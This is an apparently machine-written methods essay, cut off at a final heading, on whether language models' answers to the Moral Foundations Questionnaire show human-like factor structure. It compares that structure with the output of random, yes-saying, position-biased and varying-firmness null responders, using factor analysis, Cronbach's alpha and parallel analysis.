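# Factor structure of language model answers to moral questionnaires, compared with random and yes-saying responders

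## The moral questionnaire, its factors in people, and three ways to sample a language model

On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), people rate how much considerations such as cruelty or disrespect for authority matter to their judgments of right and wrong. The questionnaire grew out of moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Joseph first described in 2004. According to the theory, human morality rests on several distinct kinds of concern, called foundations, which people and cultures weigh differently. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Since about 2023, researchers have also given the questionnaire to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have read the scores as the models' moral profiles.

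*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) reports typical results from giving the questionnaire to 15 models. On a scale from 0 to 5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 4.25 on the care items and 1.60 on the authority items, compared with 4.11 and 2.55 across all 15 models. These averages alone may not show that GPT-4.1 has a moral outlook strong on care and weak on authority.

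The gap between the care and authority scores must partly reflect the content of the items, because a responder that agreed with everything or picked numbers at random would score about the same on both foundations. But the six authority items may still not measure a single disposition. One concerns a soldier who obeys orders he disagrees with, another the different roles of men and women, and each may get a low rating for a different reason. Psychologists speak of an authority dimension in people because those who rate one authority item highly tend to rate the others highly too. The matching evidence for a model would be that whatever raises its answer to one authority item also raises its answers to the rest, while its answers to the care items do not simply rise with them. The pattern would also have to go beyond what a habit of answering, such as a tendency to agree, could produce.

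### The two questionnaires

The most widely used version is the MFQ-30, which Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) published as the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, in two parts of 15. In the relevance part, respondents rate how relevant each consideration is to their moral thinking, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). One authority item is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority". In the agreement part, they rate statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), for example "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Each part also has one unscored item to catch inattentive respondents. In the relevance part, the item is whether someone was good at maths, which should get a low rating, and in the agreement part it is whether it is better to do good than to do bad.

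A foundation score is the sum of six ratings, so it runs from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 16.5 on authority, or 3.4 and 2.75 per item. GPT-4.1 also scores higher on care than on authority, but by a much wider margin. Researchers often group care and fairness as the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as the binding foundations, which hold groups together.

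*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the revised version, the MFQ-2. It splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards in line with merit), which makes six foundations with six items each. It also drops the relevance part, because those items had lowered the consistency of the scales and some researchers had caused confusion by using that part alone. All 36 items are now statements such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", and respondents rate how well each describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well").

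Neither the MFQ-30 nor the MFQ-2 has any reverse-keyed items, which are items where agreement counts against the trait. A reverse-keyed authority item might read "Children should learn to question authority", and the scorer would flip the answer before adding it up. Each foundation score is instead the sum of six raw ratings in the MFQ-30 and the average of six in the MFQ-2, so all 30 and all 36 scored items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait. Atari and colleagues included both virtues and vices in the MFQ-2, such as rewarding merit and punishing cheaters, but agreement with either one raises the proportionality score. A person who says yes to everything therefore gets high scores on every foundation, and the only MFQ-30 item that would reveal this habit is the maths item, which does not count towards the scores.

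### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. From it the analyst computes the correlation between every pair of items across the respondents, which for the MFQ-30 gives a 30-by-30 matrix. The method then tries to explain these correlations by a small number of unobserved dimensions, the factors. It models the standardized answer to item *j* as

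$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jm} f_m + e_j$$

where the *f*'s are a respondent's positions on the *m* factors, *e* is whatever is peculiar to the item, and each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the item reflects the factor. If two items load on one factor only, the model predicts that they correlate at the product of their loadings. In the MFQ-2 data of Atari and colleagues, two of the care items load at 0.73 and 0.74 on the care factor and close to zero on the others, so they should correlate at about 0.54. Where two items load on different factors, the product shrinks further by the correlation between the factors. The care item with a loading of 0.73 and an equality item with a loading of 0.88 would correlate at 0.64 if the two factors were identical, at 0.19 if the factors correlated at 0.3, and at zero if they were unrelated.

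Exploratory factor analysis lets every item load on every factor, and the analyst looks at which items load mainly on the same factor. The analyst chooses the number of factors separately, often using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which sum to the number of items and measure how much of the total variance each successive dimension accounts for. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size. To check whether two samples have the same factor, researchers can compare its two columns of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is the sum of the products of matching loadings divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. The coefficient equals 1 when the columns are proportional.

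Confirmatory factor analysis works the other way round. The analyst decides in advance which items belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and tests how well the restricted model reproduces the observed correlations. Four indices of fit recur in this literature:

- CFI, the comparative fit index, measures how far the model improves on a baseline in which no two items correlate. By the usual convention it should reach 0.95.
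- TLI, the Tucker–Lewis index, makes a similar comparison with a penalty for complexity and has the same threshold.
- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, expresses misfit per degree of freedom and should not exceed 0.06.
- SRMR, the standardized root mean square residual, is roughly the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, with 0.08 as the limit.

These thresholds are conventions, and a model can pass on one index while failing on another.

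Cronbach's alpha belongs to the same family of tools. For a scale of *k* items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j} s_j^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

where the numerator adds up the variances of the single items and the denominator is the variance of the total score, both across respondents. If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. The more they rise and fall together, the closer alpha comes to 1. For a six-item scale whose items have equal variances, an alpha of 0.70 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only 0.28. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for a usable scale.

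Alpha is often read as a general measure of consistency, and researchers have applied it to language models in that sense. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used it to judge the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. But alpha is calculated from variances across respondents, and it is not obvious what variance across respondents means when all the questionnaires come from one model.

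### What the answers of people show

Norwegian data illustrate the human pattern well. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares models with 1,282 members of a web panel who filled in a Norwegian MFQ-30 in 2021. Enstad and Finseraas released the dataset. Scores run from 6 to 36 because the Norwegian scale starts at 1.

| Foundation | Mean | Alpha | Correlation with care | with fairness | with loyalty | with authority |
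|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 0.62 | | | | |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 0.64 | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 22.0 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Purity | 20.0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, the three binding foundations correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, and pairs from different groups correlate at only 0.08 to 0.37. The division into individualizing and binding foundations is therefore much clearer than the division into five. Unreliable scales correlate less strongly than the traits behind them, and the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. This raises the correlation between care and fairness from 0.61 to 0.97, and between loyalty and authority from 0.67 to 0.96. The correction is probably somewhat too large, because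 alpha tends to understate reliability. Even so, after accounting for measurement error, these Norwegians hardly differ in how much they value care relative to fairness.

Psychologists have argued for more than a decade over how many factors the MFQ-30 has. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reviews earlier studies and finds that a model with five correlated factors usually fit better than simpler models but still fit badly. In the largest sample from the original validation, 26,014 Americans who answered online, the five-factor model had an acceptable RMSEA of 0.048 but a CFI of only 0.824. Most later studies of the full form found no better fit, and some found CFIs below 0.70. Zakharin and Bates then tested the competing models on their own sample of 2,039 British respondents. All three models fit badly, with a CFI of 0.699 for two factors, 0.724 for five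 factors, and 0.719 for five factors under two broader ones.

Other groups have drawn different conclusions from similar data. Smith and colleagues, and Hatemi and colleagues, found two dimensions where the theory predicts five. *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021) studied British voters with extra items on liberty and settled on three factors, named traditionalism, compassion and liberty. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (Doğruyol and colleagues, 2019), however, reported that a short form keeps its five factors across 30 Western and non-Western societies. Zakharin and Bates give a CFI of 0.94 for that analysis, which covered only the relevance items.

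The relevance items fit better on their own, which suggests that the poor fit arises partly because the format of a question affects the answers. People who use the upper end of the relevance scale do so for items of every foundation, which creates correlations that no moral factor explains. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, pooled five samples totaling 464,229 people and found that the fit improved greatly once the model allowed for the two kinds of item.

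Zakharin and Bates went furthest in this direction. Their final model reached a CFI of 0.964 on their own data and also fitted four further samples. It keeps care and fairness but splits purity into purity and sanctity, and loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. To these seven foundations it adds a factor for each question format, factors for the individualizing and binding groups, a factor for political leaning, and a general factor on which every item loads positively. The general factor could be an overall level of moral concern or acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items whatever they say. Because all the items are forward-keyed, the questionnaire cannot separate strong moral views from yes-saying, even with thousands of human respondents, and there is no reason to expect it to do better with a language model.

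The individual scales also have low reliability. The Norwegian alphas of 0.62 to 0.72 are typical of the full form, and shorter forms have lower alphas. The Dutch validation study *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* found alphas below 0.53 for every foundation in the 20-item version.

The MFQ-2 fixes part of this problem. Among 3,902 people in 19 nations, Atari and colleagues obtained a CFI of 0.979 for six factors with a method that lets items load on several factors. The CFI was 0.896 with the strict confirmatory version, which assigns each item to one foundation. It was lower because some items load more strongly on another foundation than on their own. The purity item "I think the human body should be treated like a temple" loads at 0.21 on purity and 0.37 on authority, and an item about the loyalty of sports teams loads at 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36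 on authority.

Atari and colleagues found the two broad groups in American data, with care and equality in one and the remaining four foundations in the other. But when they repeated the analysis in each of the 19 nations, the foundations formed a single cluster in 16 of them. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru equality grouped with purity.

Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, re-analysed the MFQ-2 answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. Six factors fitted well, with a CFI of 0.980, but a single factor for all 36 items also reached 0.956, above the conventional threshold. The individualizing scale had an alpha of 0.40, and the individualizing and binding factors correlated at 0.97, so they were barely distinguishable. Wild and colleagues consider cultural differences and the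 wording of the items as explanations. A shared tendency to agree would have the same effect, since every item is forward-keyed, and mean scores above 4 out of 5 on care, loyalty, authority and proportionality are consistent with this.

There is therefore no single human factor structure to test a model against. The split between individualizing and binding foundations is clear in the Norwegian and American samples but weak or absent in many others. A model whose answers lack this split differs from Norwegians and Americans, but perhaps not from people in general. If a model's answers showed one strong general factor, they would resemble the Ghanaian data about as much as they would resemble the answers of a responder who agrees with everything.

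### Profile and structure

A model can resemble people in its profile or in its structure. A profile is a set of average scores, such as high care and low authority. Structure is the way answers vary together across respondents, which correlations, loadings and alpha describe. The two are mathematically independent. If every respondent's answers to the authority items went up by one point, the profile would change but the correlations would not. Someone could also produce a thousand questionnaires by taking the average Norwegian rating for each item and adding separate random noise to each answer. Those questionnaires would match the human profile but have no structure.

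The Norwegian study shows how closely a model's five scores can match the Norwegian averages. Andersen and Dichas measured the gap with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences on scores where people vary widely. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, the squared distance was 3.65 after averaging over both directions of the answer scale. With five scores, members of the sample lie at an average squared distance of 5 from their own mean, so Gemma 4 is closer to that mean than respondents are on average. This is not evidence that its answers have the correlations in the table above, which Andersen and Dichas say their procedure cannot test. They presented each item in a fresh conversation and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the digits 1 to 6. When they tried to simulate whole questionnaires from these probabilities, the covariances between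 items fell towards zero because each answer was drawn independently of the others.

A model can produce a human-looking profile without responding to the content of the items. Three of the six models in the study failed a check based on the two attention items, yet their flat answers looked close to human ones on average. A responder whose ratings centre on 3.5, the middle of the scale, scores 21 on every foundation, which is close to the Norwegian means of 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity.

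### Three ways to sample a language model

To look for factor structure, researchers need many completed questionnaires with different answers. With people, each questionnaire comes from a different person. With language models, researchers can get the questionnaires in three ways, and the meaning of the differences between questionnaires depends on the method.

In a model panel, each language model counts as one respondent. This comes closest to a human survey and can test whether models differ from one another along the same lines as people. But Costa and colleagues' 15 models would be too few respondents to estimate a correlation matrix for 30 items properly. Many models also share a developer or much of their training text, which makes them less independent than 15 unrelated people.

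A repeated sample consists of many questionnaires completed by one model under the same instructions. The answers differ because the software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Costa and colleagues asked each question ten times at a low temperature of 0.1, with the model in a given role. The average standard deviation of a rating was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 points for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, so there may be almost no variation to correlate. If the researcher submits each item separately, as Costa and colleagues did, the random draws are independent and the expected correlations between items are zero whatever the model is like. A repeated sample can show structure only if the model answers several items in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

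A persona sample also comes from one model, which the researcher instructs to answer as a series of different people. Costa and colleagues used 100 short descriptions of characters. The ratings now differed far more, with a standard deviation across personas of between 0.66 and 1.04 points depending on the model. Separate questioning does less damage here, because the persona is common to all the items. Write $\mu_{pj}$ for the model's expected rating of item *j* in the role of persona *p*. For two items *j* and *k*, the total covariance is then

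$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_j, Y_k) = \mathrm{Cov}_p(\mu_{pj}, \mu_{pk}) + \mathrm{E}_p\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_j, Y_k \mid p)\big]$$

When each question is asked separately, the last term, the covariance within a persona, is zero, and the term before it, the covariance between personas, remains. Three of the personas suggest what that covariance might look like. Averaged over the models, one scored 4.58 on authority and 4.40 on purity, and another scored 1.64 and 1.02, as would happen if the two foundations varied together. A third scored 4.74 on loyalty but only about 3 on authority and purity. These numbers illustrate the design but cannot establish a factor, because Costa and colleagues picked the three personas for their large shifts and measured how much the ratings vary without analysing how they vary together.

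Correlations in a persona sample also depend on which characters the researcher chose and how the model portrays different kinds of people. For example, a model could have learned from its training text that religious traditionalists tend to value both obedience and chastity. Its persona answers would then show a binding factor much like the human one, even if its answers without a persona showed no such factor.

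## What responders without moral differences produce

Any set of completed questionnaires yields a correlation matrix with eigenvalues and loadings. To judge whether these reflect moral dimensions, researchers need to know what the same analysis returns for null responders, simulated respondents who do not differ in their moral views. Four kinds resemble ways a language model might answer: at random, with a tendency to agree, with a preference for one position in the list of options, and with the same opinions as every other respondent but expressed more or less firmly. Simple algebra gives the result for each kind on the 30-item MFQ-30. The figures below are calculated from stated assumptions unless the sentence names a study.

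### Random answers

A random responder draws each rating independently of the others, so no two items are correlated in the population, whatever their average ratings, and all 30 eigenvalues of the population correlation matrix equal 1. Repeated samples from one model behave the same way when the researcher submits each item in a fresh conversation.

In a finite sample, correlations miss zero by chance. With 50 respondents they typically miss it by about 0.14, and 30 items form 435 pairs. Some of these chance correlations line up, which pushes the first eigenvalues above 1 and the last ones below it. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, use a result from random matrix theory to say how far. For *J* items and *n* respondents, the eigenvalues of pure noise lie approximately between

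$$\left(1-\sqrt{J/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(1+\sqrt{J/n}\right)^2$$

With 30 items and 50 respondents, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.1 and the smallest about 0.05. With 1,000 respondents, they range from about 0.7 to 1.4. In a panel of 15 models, the size that Costa and colleagues used, the largest would be about 5.8. At most 14 eigenvalues could then differ from zero, and those 14 would average 2.1 because all 30 must sum to 30.

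The Kaiser criterion, the default in common statistical packages such as SPSS and SAS, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, on the grounds that a factor should explain more variance than a single item does. When answers to a 30-item questionnaire are random, theory predicts that about 12 of the 30 eigenvalues will exceed 1 with 50 respondents, and about 14 with 1,000. A researcher who followed the rule would therefore report a dozen or so moral dimensions in random data, and a larger sample would not help.

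Parallel analysis avoids this because its threshold depends on the size of the dataset. In the variant that Braeken and van Assen recommend, the researcher computes the eigenvalues of many random datasets of the same size, then compares each observed eigenvalue, starting with the largest, with the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. The researcher retains factors until an observed eigenvalue fails to exceed its threshold. For 30 items, the threshold for the first factor is a little over 3 with 50 respondents and about 1.4 with 1,000.

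This procedure guards only against sampling noise. Because the items in the random datasets are independent, any tendency that all the real items share will produce a factor that passes the test, even if the tendency is trivial. If every pair of items correlated at only 0.02, the first eigenvalue among 1,000 respondents would be about 1.6, and parallel analysis would keep it.

Parallel analysis can also miss real factors. Braeken and van Assen give the true eigenvalues for *K* factors with *J* items each, where every item has loading *a* and the factors correlate at φ. From the second to the *K*th, they all equal

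$$1 + (J-1)a^2 - J\varphi a^2$$

If a questionnaire measured five distinct foundations with six items each, loadings of 0.55 and correlations of 0.8 between the foundations, its second to fifth eigenvalues would be only 1.06. Random data from 1,000 respondents produce values of 1.2 or more in those positions, so parallel analysis would report one factor instead of five. Simulations have repeatedly found this weakness with short scales and strongly related factors, and the MFQ-30 fits that description well. A single factor in a model's answers may therefore come from yes-saying or from several foundations that are too strongly correlated for the method to separate.

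### Yes-saying and position bias

A yes-sayer adds the same amount to every rating. Let $b_i$ be the amount for respondent *i*, positive for yes-sayers and negative for no-sayers, and let each answer also contain independent noise *e*. Every pair of items then has the same correlation,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If 30 items all correlate with each other at $r$, their correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of $1+29r$ and 29 eigenvalues of $1-r$. With $r = 0.3$, these are 9.7 and 0.7. Factor analysis would show a single general factor that accounts for 30% of the variance, with a loading of about 0.55 on every item.

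The scales would also look acceptably reliable. For six items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, Cronbach's alpha is $6r/(1+5r)$, or 0.72 here, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. A high alpha therefore does not show that the authority items measure respect for authority. Scores for two different foundations also correlate at 0.72 in this example, because the authority items correlate as strongly with the care items as with each other. The standard correction for unreliability would raise that correlation to exactly 1.

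Yes-saying in people is weaker than this but can still distort a factor analysis. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* reports that an index of acquiescence had a standard deviation of 0.37 points among Brazilian students who rated themselves on a five-point scale. When the researchers did not correct for this tendency, it formed a factor of its own, and one of the intended dimensions, amity, disappeared. An equally strong tendency on the six-point scale of the MFQ-30 would have a variance of about 0.2. With a noise variance of 1.5, items would correlate at 0.12. The first eigenvalue would be 4.6, large enough to produce a conspicuous factor, but each six-item scale would have an alpha of only 0.46, too low to look reliable.

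A respondent may also have a different bias in each of the two parts of the MFQ-30. If items in the same part correlate at *r* and items in different parts correlate at *c*, the two largest eigenvalues are $1+14r+15c$ and $1+14r-15c$. When *r* is 0.3 and the biases are unrelated (*c* = 0), both eigenvalues are 5.2, and the two factors separate the relevance items from the agreement items. If the biases correlate at 0.5, the eigenvalues are 7.5 and 3.0. Neither factor reflects the foundations, because each foundation has three items in each part. A researcher who counted factors without reading the loadings could still mistake the two factors for the individualizing and binding groups.

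Position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place or label, has the same effect as yes-saying when the order of the options is fixed. If the scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a model that tends to pick the last option looks like a yes-sayer, and one that tends to pick the first looks like a no-sayer. Averaging over several option orders is one way to separate position bias from yes-saying. If the bias is so strong that each respondent gives the same answer to every item, but that answer differs between respondents, all correlations equal 1, the first eigenvalue is 30 and alpha is 1, which a reader might mistake for a perfect scale. If that answer is the same for all respondents, there is no variance, and correlations and alpha are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero.

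*Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* distinguishes two kinds of careless respondents. People who pick answers at random tend to lower the correlations between items, while people who give the same answer to every item tend to raise them. The net effect on a dataset that contains both is hard to predict.

### Separating a trait from a bias

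Psychologists usually deal with yes-saying by adding reverse-keyed items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write down the model behind this practice. They use it for personality and risk-taking questionnaires, but the algebra holds for any rating scale. Respondent *i* answers item *j* with

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + e_{ij}$$

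where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's position on the trait, *b* is the response bias and *e* is noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones.

Leaving noise aside, a respondent's average over the forward items is $F_i = \theta_i + b_i$ and the average over the reverse items is $R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$. The bias raises both averages, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Half the difference between them therefore gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias:

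$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i - R_i), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i + R_i) - m$$

A respondent might average 4 on the forward-keyed authority items of a 0-to-5 questionnaire and 3 on newly written reverse-keyed ones. The midpoint is 2.5, so the trait estimate is 3.0 and the bias estimate is 1.0. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have given a score of 4.

The same reasoning works for a whole sample. The covariance of the two averages across respondents is

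$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,R) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta+b,\; b-\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The terms that contain the covariance of trait and bias cancel, so this equation holds even if people with strong views also tend to agree more. The covariance of the forward and reverse averages is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. When noise is negligible and trait and bias are unrelated, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance between respondents, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages. For a correlation of −0.5, that share is 25%. Meyer and colleagues use this test to compare 56 language models with people.

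Questionnaires such as the MFQ-30 and the MFQ-2 have only forward-keyed items, so there is no *R*, only the average $F = \theta + b$. When trait and bias are unrelated, the variance of *F* is the sum of their variances. With a shared variance of 0.6 and a noise variance of 1.4, two items correlate at 0.3 whether the 0.6 comes all from the trait, all from bias, or half from each.

*Awareness Is Bliss* (D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2022) shows that factor analysis can miss yes-saying when all items are forward-keyed. It reports on 14,400 simulated datasets in which respondents had real traits and some also tended to agree with items regardless of content. Among scales measuring two traits, when this tendency was strong and half of the items were reverse-keyed, parallel analysis on ordinary correlations kept an extra factor for it more than 99% of the time. When all items were forward-keyed,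 parallel analysis kept the extra factor less than 1% of the time, because the loadings on the trait factors had absorbed the equally strong tendency. The absence of a separate yes-saying factor in an analysis of the MFQ is therefore not evidence that the answers are free of yes-saying.

Reverse-keyed items also cause problems. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, simulated 400 people answering 30 items, of which 4, 8 or 12 were reverse-keyed. Some of the simulated people read a few items, worked out what the questionnaire was about and answered the rest without noticing the reversals. When 10% of the 400 did this, the reverse-keyed items already formed a separate factor, whatever their content. *Measuring single constructs by single items* adds that balanced keying removes acquiescence completely only under improbable assumptions, such as both kinds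 of item attracting equal amounts of it. If reversed items were added to the MFQ and formed a separate factor, that factor would most likely reflect the wording rather than a new moral dimension.

Meyer and colleagues suggest another remedy that doesn't require rewriting any moral statements, printing the answer scale in reverse order for half of the items. Nobody has tested this yet. It should expose a preference for the first or last option, because the same position would mean agreement on some items and disagreement on others. It would not expose a tendency to choose the words "strongly agree" wherever they appear.

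An all-forward questionnaire with several scales does contain some usable information. Write $\theta_f$ and $\theta_g$ for a respondent's positions on two foundations. If bias is unrelated to both, two items from foundation *f* have a covariance of $\mathrm{Var}(\theta_f)+\mathrm{Var}(b)$, and an item from *f* and an item from *g* have a covariance of $\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_f,\theta_g)+\mathrm{Var}(b)$. Averaging the covariances within the two foundations and subtracting the covariance between them removes the bias:

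$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\theta_f)+\mathrm{Var}(\theta_g)\right]-\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_f,\theta_g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\theta_f-\theta_g)$$

The MFQ can thus measure how much respondents differ in valuing care relative to authority, but not how much they differ in overall moral concern. If respondents differ only in yes-saying, they show no differences in how they value any foundation relative to another. A clear division between individualizing and binding items would therefore rule out uniform yes-saying as the whole explanation, but another null responder produces the same division.

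### One set of opinions, held more or less firmly

Suppose that all respondents share the same moral opinions, so that every one of them rates care high and authority low. They differ only in how far their answers move from the middle of the scale towards those opinions, and in how readily they agree. The answer of respondent *i* to item *j* is

$$x_{ij} = m + w_i(\mu_j - m) + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared opinion on the item and $w_i$ is the firmness with which the respondent expresses it. A firmness of 1 reproduces the shared opinion and a firmness of 0 gives answers scattered around the midpoint. If firmness and yes-saying are unrelated, two items have the covariance

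$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,x_k) = (\mu_j-m)(\mu_k-m)\,\mathrm{Var}(w) + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

The product in front of Var(*w*) is positive if the shared opinions on the two items lie on the same side of the midpoint, and negative if they lie on opposite sides. Differences in firmness therefore add positive covariance among the items that everyone rates high and among those that everyone rates low, and negative covariance between the two sets.

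Suppose that, on a 0-to-5 scale with a midpoint of 2.5, the individualizing items are set at 4 and the binding items at 1.5, close to the 4.25 on care and 1.60 on authority that Costa and colleagues found for GPT-4.1. Let Var(*w*) be 0.1, Var(*b*) be 0.2 and the noise variance 1.5. The covariance is then 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.425 between two individualizing items, 0.3 between two binding items, and 0.05 between an individualizing and a binding item. Averaging six items reduces the noise variance to 0.25, so two individualizing scales correlate at 0.425/(0.425 + 0.25), or 0.63. The first two eigenvalues of the 30-item matrix are 4.1 and 3.2 and all others are below 1, so the data contain two factors. The table compares the scale correlations with those of the 1,282 Norwegians.

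| Source of the answers | Within the individualizing group | Within the binding group | Across the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying alone, *r* = 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shared opinions at 4 and 1.5, varying firmness | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Shared opinions at the Norwegian averages, varying firmness | 0.54 | 0.44–0.45 | 0.37–0.44 |
| Norwegian respondents | 0.61 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.08–0.37 |

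Respondents with identical opinions thus reproduce the division that psychologists find in Norwegians and Americans. Raising Var(*b*) to 0.3 makes the match closer, with correlations of 0.68, 0.62 and 0.21. But the same mechanism does not explain the Norwegian data, because Norwegians rate the binding items close to the midpoint, and the responder produces almost no division between the groups when given their averages. The risk that this division appears without moral differences is greatest for a language model that rates care far above the midpoint and authority far below it.

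Careless people produce something very similar to varying firmness. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a seven-point job satisfaction scale. Most workers are satisfied and score well above the midpoint of 4, while inattentive workers as a group score near 4, so their firmness is close to zero.

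Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, measured how common inattention was among 1,112 Turkish university students who filled in a questionnaire about sustainable development. One item told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 of them (11.33%) chose something else. If those students had a firmness of 0 and the rest had a firmness of 1, Var(*w*) would be 0.1133 × 0.8867, or about 0.10, the value in the example above. However, Ertuna and colleagues also found signs that the careless students tended to agree, rather than simply answering around the midpoint.

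Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) showed in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* that careless answers can produce false correlations in psychiatric research. They gave 386 online participants symptom questionnaires and a learning task. Each questionnaire contained an item with an impossible or very unlikely answer, and 85 participants gave at least one such answer. On a scale for hypomania, which few people endorse, these careless participants averaged 10.2 points and the attentive ones 3.9. On a scale for behavioural inhibition, the averages were almost equal, at 7.9 and 7.7. Careless participants therefore appeared to have symptoms on scales where healthy people score low. They also did worse on the task, so hypomania seemed to go with poor learning. The false correlations vanished once the researchers excluded the careless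 participants.

Zorowitz and colleagues also found that false positives become more common as the sample grows. Careless answers shift the population correlation away from zero, and a larger sample detects that shift more reliably. With thousands of questionnaires from language models, random noise is a minor concern, but even small differences in firmness will produce significant correlations.

Language models' responses could vary in firmness even if they all reflected the same moral view. In a model panel, small models may answer near the middle of the scale while larger ones express opinions they all learned from similar training. In a persona sample, some roles may weaken the model's usual opinions more than others.

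Some researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from all of that respondent's answers before computing correlations. This works well against pure yes-saying, leaving items correlated at only −0.03, but it also removes any real differences in overall moral concern. It fails when firmness varies. The responder in the example still has correlations of 0.41 within the individualizing group and 0.17 within the binding group, and the correlation across the groups becomes −0.56. The division looks sharper than before, as if respondents had to choose between protecting individuals and holding groups together.

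A better check is to compare the model's answers with what this responder can produce. Its answers share variation only through firmness and yes-saying, so they can yield at most two factors, or three if the two parts of the questionnaire have separate biases. The size of an item's firmness loading also follows from its average rating, because firmness shifts ratings more on items whose averages are further from the midpoint. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* uses this relation in human data. It derives the loadings expected on one component from each item's average rating, rescaled so that the midpoint is 0 and the ends are −1 and 1, and adds another component for acquiescence. If the same calculation predicted a language model's loadings, the model's answers would give no reason to assume separate moral dimensions.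 The prediction is approximate because real ratings cannot leave the scale, which matters most for items with averages near 0 or 5.

The responder also cannot separate care from fairness when it holds the same opinion on both. For this responder, the quantity derived above, half the variance of $\theta_f-\theta_g$, equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_f-\mu_g)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, which is 0.31 between an individualizing and a binding foundation and zero between care and fairness. Separation within a group therefore distinguishes a model from this responder better than separation between the groups does. A model passes this test if its care items correlate more strongly with each other than with its fairness items.

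In the Norwegian sample, MFQ-30 items barely correlate more within scales than between them. If all items have equal variances, the alphas imply an average correlation of about 0.22 between items on the same individualizing scale, and the correlation of 0.61 between the care and fairness scales implies 0.21 between care items and fairness items. Loyalty and purity are slightly more distinct, with average item correlations of about 0.30 within the scales and 0.26 between them. The MFQ-2 is better for testing whether a model separates the foundations, since Atari and colleagues found six separable factors across their human samples. A model that failed to separate care from equality on the MFQ-2 would differ from those samples, while a model that failed to separate care from fairness on the MFQ-30 would resemble the Norwegian sample.

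### Rotation towards the human solution

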